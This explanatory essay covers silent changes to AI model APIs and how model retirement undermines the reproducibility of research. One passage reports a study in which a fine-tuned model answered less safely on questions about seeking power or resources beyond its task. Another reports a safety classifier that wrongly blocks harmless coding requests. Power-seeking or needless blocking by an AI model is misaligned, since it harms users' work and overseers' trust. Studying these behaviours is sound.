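When Cai and colleagues asked models what they were, the answers gave at most the model family and its developer. A system prompt could also make several models answer that they were Llama. The team then trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version, but these were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a better method, which uses prompts whose two highest-scoring next tokens are nearly tied. If their scores differ by $d$, the software picks the higher-scoring one with probability $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$ at temperature $T$. When $d$ is 0.01, that probability is 50.2% at a temperature of 1 but 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. At temperatures near zero, a prompt with tied tokens therefore produces both of them, but even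 a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and then only one appears.

The team sends many one-token inputs at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps any that give more than one answer. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, then three times each at every later check. On altered open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same price.

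In a field trial, the team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight. Together AI explained one of these changes in its changelog. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. Anyone who missed the changelog and kept using the old name would have been collecting data from the new model.

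The method has limits for closed models. It requires access to the first token the model produces, so it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. It also requires a temperature close to zero, which some newer models do not allow. A wider search for tied prompts succeeded on 78% of 131 endpoints, but it excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average.

A provider could also send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this. The auditor runs the advertised model locally, measures how improbable each of the endpoint's answers is under that model, and counts the extreme cases. The test first adjusts for differences that an honest provider might introduce, such as a different temperature. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting that 10% of answers came from a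 substitute in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. The auditor needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the test on a closed model. And because the test allows for honest differences in settings, an endpoint could pass and still fail to reproduce a published score.

### How small a change could a study miss?

These tests show only that something changed, so researchers who want to know whether a particular behaviour changed still have to retest it. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford argues that most of them do so with an uncalibrated instrument. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), he asks researchers to compare an unchanged model with itself, to see how much apparent drift is noise; to state the smallest change they could have detected; and, if they find no change, to say how large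 a change their data cannot rule out. He complains that neither the 2023 ChatGPT study nor Kirgis and colleagues state the resolution of their measurements.

Kaplan's minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. This equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the false-alarm rate and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, halving the minimum takes four times as many questions. In his tests, he could detect a shift of about 3 percentage points with 30 questions in six wordings each if the model nearly always gave the safe answer. For models whose answers varied more, the minimum was 6.5 to 11 points.

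The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the drift that Kirgis and colleagues could have missed. In October their human graders gave the GPT-4o endpoint an average of 12.7 for negative behaviour per turn, with a standard error of 1.48. If the August run was equally noisy, the difference between the two runs has a standard error of about 2.1, and the minimum detectable drift is about 5.9, nearly half the October score. However, the comparison over time used GPT-5's grades rather than human ones, and matching the conversations by prompt could improve the precision. GPT-4o might therefore have changed substantially even though its results were "about the same", but the reversal in GPT-5 is large enough to detect despite this noise.

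A precise test can still miss a change if it uses the wrong settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, then asked it questions about whether it would seek more power or resources than its task required. It gave the safe answer almost as often as a version trained only on good advice when its reasoning was on, but 30 percentage points less often when reasoning was off.

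### Faults that providers have confirmed

Most changes that outsiders detect remain suspicions, but sometimes the provider confirms one, as Anthropic did with the faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises the company's account: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. One bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew in the last week. Another affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from 26 August to 5 September (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems internally.

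At their peak, the faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If they occurred at random, someone who sent ten requests at that point had a 17% chance of getting ten normal answers ($0.84^{10}$). If they had affected 1% of requests, the chance would have been 90%. Averages change little when most answers are normal, and Anthropic's API returned no logprobs. Users noticed first, probably because there were so many of them.

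In spring 2026 people again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its programming tool, Claude Code, and two related products. The API was unaffected, so a monitor on it would have found nothing. On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort and told users. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. That line had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop on one of them.

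Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap between OpenAI's products. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, although OpenAI offers that API endpoint for evaluating the chat model. A researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT has changed therefore has to test ChatGPT itself. To do this, research assistants on Kirgis's team copied and pasted 20 turns of each conversation.

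## What happens to published findings when a model is withdrawn?

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, its family of code-writing models, that Thursday. Many researchers had been using it. *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an essay written in response, counted 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. That was probably an undercount, because the search covered only one preprint site. OpenAI advised users to switch to GPT-3.5, which was worse than Codex in some settings.

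After protests, OpenAI offered to let researchers keep using Codex for a limited time if they applied and the company approved them. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, gives both 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024 as shutdown dates for the Codex model code-davinci-002. The researchers' access probably ended on the later date.

After Codex shut down, outsiders could no longer check published results about it or try variations that the original authors hadn't thought of, although the shutdown didn't make those results false. For example, Ahmed and colleagues studied whether adding facts about a program to the prompt helps a model to summarise code, and measured the effect of each kind of fact on code-davinci-002. When Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat the study, they had to leave out that measurement.

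### Notice periods and lifespans

OpenAI now gives more notice. In its 2026 policy, it promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat. Previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. But it doesn't always keep to the policy. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and the last snapshots of GPT-4o, although both are general models and it gave no safety or compliance reason on its deprecations page.

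Notice gives businesses time to move their software to another model. For researchers it is a last chance to rerun an experiment, and it does nothing for someone who reads the paper a year later. The total time that a model is available matters more to them, and it varies a lot:

| Model | Released | Shut down | Full months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 1 March 2023 | 13 September 2024 | 18 |
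| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 13 September 2024 | 15 |
| gpt-4-0314 | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| gpt-5-chat-latest | 7 August 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 11 |
| gpt-5.3-chat-latest | 3 March 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 5 |

The first four are the snapshots in the 2023 study of ChatGPT. The last of them shut down on schedule. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported the shutdown four days later, and endoflife.date, a site that tracks the lifespans of software products, gives the same date. Nobody can now rerun any part of the 2023 study through OpenAI's standard API. The fifth is the endpoint whose behaviour reversed between August and October 2025 in the study of delusional conversations, so nobody can investigate that reversal further either.

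From 10 January 2024, OpenAI restricted the March 2023 snapshots to people who already used them. An independent group that had never used gpt-4-0314 therefore had less than six months to check the ChatGPT study after it appeared, though existing users could run the snapshot for another two years.

A request to a retired model fails, but the user may not realize it. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that some programs caught the error and displayed it as if the model had written it. Research code with the same flaw could mark every error message as a wrong answer and report a very low score.

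Wolfrath and colleagues compared the publication dates of biomedical papers with the retirement dates of the models used in them. In 41.6% of 8,931 mentions, the model was already retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. It was already retired in 256 cases, including 57 of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was available for about 16 months, and peer review can take up much of a period that short.

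The 41.6% figure is already out of date, because Wolfrath's team counted GPT-4o as having no retirement date. GPT-4o accounts for about 1,300 of the mentions, so the share could now be as high as 56%. The team also used a GPT-4o snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to extract the model names from the abstracts. OpenAI will shut down that snapshot on 14 January 2027, but the team used it through Microsoft's Azure, which may keep it longer.

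### A shutdown by government order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) explains that officials feared hostile users could get round the safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, without notice to customers.

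The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day with a new safety classifier that looks for dangerous requests. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A team that started a coding benchmark on 10 June and finished it in July would have tested two services under one name, and some of the July answers might have come from Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a request, so the team could exclude those answers if its software had recorded the notices.

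This interruption lasted 19 days, so it probably did little lasting harm to research. But a provider cannot promise advance notice of an order that takes effect immediately, and OpenAI's exception for compliance would cover a similar case. Researchers running an open-weight model on their own computers could have kept working.

### How much of the damage comes from withdrawn models?

A missing model is only one possible reason an old study can't be reproduced. Angermeir and colleagues give the best evidence on how much it matters. Of the 85 software engineering papers they examined, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 could be run. The team reran each of these up to 30 times, with a budget of $500 per study and no help from the original authors. They counted an original figure as reproducible if it fell within a 95% interval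 calculated from the reruns.

The team could not reproduce all the figures in any of the five studies. It judged two partly reproducible (Zhou et al. and Xiao et al.) and three not reproducible (Pan et al., Ahmed et al. and Siddiq et al.).

| Study | Task | Original figures within the interval | Example: original figure and rerun interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan | Translating code | 0 of 2 | 79.9% of translations from Python worked; 45.6% to 55.3% |
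| Ahmed | Summarising code | None | Score of 16.38 for Python; 14.51 to 15.49 |
| Siddiq | Writing search patterns | 5 of 26 | 11.8% matched the correct pattern at the first attempt; 7.5% to 9.2% |
| Zhou | Finding security flaws | About two-thirds | 75.2% of reported flaws were real; 53.1% to 81.5% |
| Xiao | Parsing computer logs | 25 of 32 | Score of 0.881 for Mac logs; 0.896 to 0.902 |

The pass mark is stricter for studies whose reruns vary less. Zhou's 75.2% passed because the reruns varied so much that almost any figure between 53% and 81% would have passed. Xiao's 0.881 missed by only 0.015, but it failed because the reruns hardly varied. Judged by the size of the gap, Xiao's study held up well and Pan's did not.

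Ahmed's result is the most worrying because the conclusion changed as well as the numbers. In the reruns, adding facts about the program still slightly improved the summaries for Java but made them worse for Python and PHP. The team that did the reruns suspects it used a newer version of GPT-3.5 that needed different prompts, but nobody can be sure because Ahmed's paper didn't name a version.

Angermeir's team also listed the problems in the 18 papers that had looked usable. Retired models affected five papers, missing files six, conflicts between software versions six, and faulty code five. Many papers had several of these problems. All five papers with retired models had at least one other fault, so they would still have needed repairs if OpenAI had kept every old model running.

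In ten of the 18 papers, the code also didn't specify which version of the model to use, and eight of the original 85 papers referred only to "ChatGPT" or "LLM" without naming a model. The conferences had awarded some papers a badge for reusable materials, but a year later half of those papers no longer met its requirements.

So providers are not to blame for most of these failures, but their share will grow. Angermeir's team tested the papers only about a year after publication, and providers have shut down more models since. These include gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which the team used for four of its five reruns. OpenAI announced the retirement of both models on 22 April 2026, four days after the end of the conference where the team presented its results, and shut them down in October.

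### What authors can preserve

The easiest precaution is to report the exact snapshot and the dates of the experiment. While the snapshot is available, others can repeat the experiment on that model. After the shutdown, readers can at least tell which papers used the same model and whether a known fault affected the service at the time. If Pan's paper had named its snapshot, Angermeir's team would have known whether a difference between versions could explain the gap.

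Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require this information, just as clinical studies have to report the lot numbers of drugs. Some medical checklists already ask for it, but authors don't consistently comply. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) call for standard reporting in psychology too, and for researchers to prioritize open models. Researchers need both, because a reporting standard identifies the model that produced a result but can't restore access to a model that has been withdrawn.

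Saving the prompts and every raw answer preserves more, because researchers can then recheck their conclusions without new measurements. Sarkar (2026) did this with his own earlier work in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*. He had repeatedly asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, then ranked the models by how much each one's lists for the same prompt overlapped on average. When he recalculated the ranking on many random resamples of the prompts, the worst model stayed last in 99% of them, but the top model kept first place in only 68%, and its score was based on just three prompts. Of the seven claims and assumptions he examined, only one remained strongly supported.

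The data Sarkar had saved also limited his audit. A DeepSeek model had returned no answers in 27 logged attempts, and he had concluded that it was inaccessible. He now suspects that his software hadn't waited long enough. A few new requests might have settled the question, but the host had withdrawn the model. He also had to leave another model out of one analysis because he had started saving raw answers only partway through the project.

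The debate over how well ChatGPT identifies prime numbers also depended on new prompts. The original questions were all about primes, so saved answers to them could not have shown how the models treated composites. If Narayanan and Kapoor had not thought of testing composites until November 2026, all four snapshots would have been gone.

Authors can also run the same experiment on an open-weight model as a control and store a copy of that model. If someone repeats the study ten years later and the stored model gets its original score, the prompts, data and scoring must still work. If a newer closed model then scores differently from the old one, the likely reason is a change in the model or the service around it. Nobody can check the original closed-model score, but if the stored model shows the same effect, the finding no longer depends on that score. Angermeir and colleagues suggest such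 comparisons, though they didn't test whether they improve reproducibility. About half of the 85 papers they examined had none.

It is important to keep a copy of the model's weights. Sarkar's eight models were all open-weight, but he used them through a commercial host, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend archiving the weights alongside the paper. This is easy for small models but much harder for the largest. One of Sarkar's models has 675 billion parameters, which take up 1.35 terabytes at two bytes each, and few university groups have the hardware to run it.

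### What providers can preserve

Only the provider can preserve a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* lists limits on research into past models among the downsides of retiring them, but the company says it can't keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

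Anthropic's promise to store the weights means that it could bring an old model back, for instance to settle a dispute about an important result. The promise does not include public access, so outsiders cannot use the model until the company brings it back.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers on its website, and on the API to people who apply. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant API access liberally, but makes no commitment to do the same for other models. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model is shut down.

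These arrangements are better than nothing, but as with the Codex programme in 2023, the company decides who may check results about its own model. Weights are also only part of a service. Anyone repeating a 2024 study of how Opus 3 behaved on Anthropic's website would also need the system prompt and filters the site used at the time.
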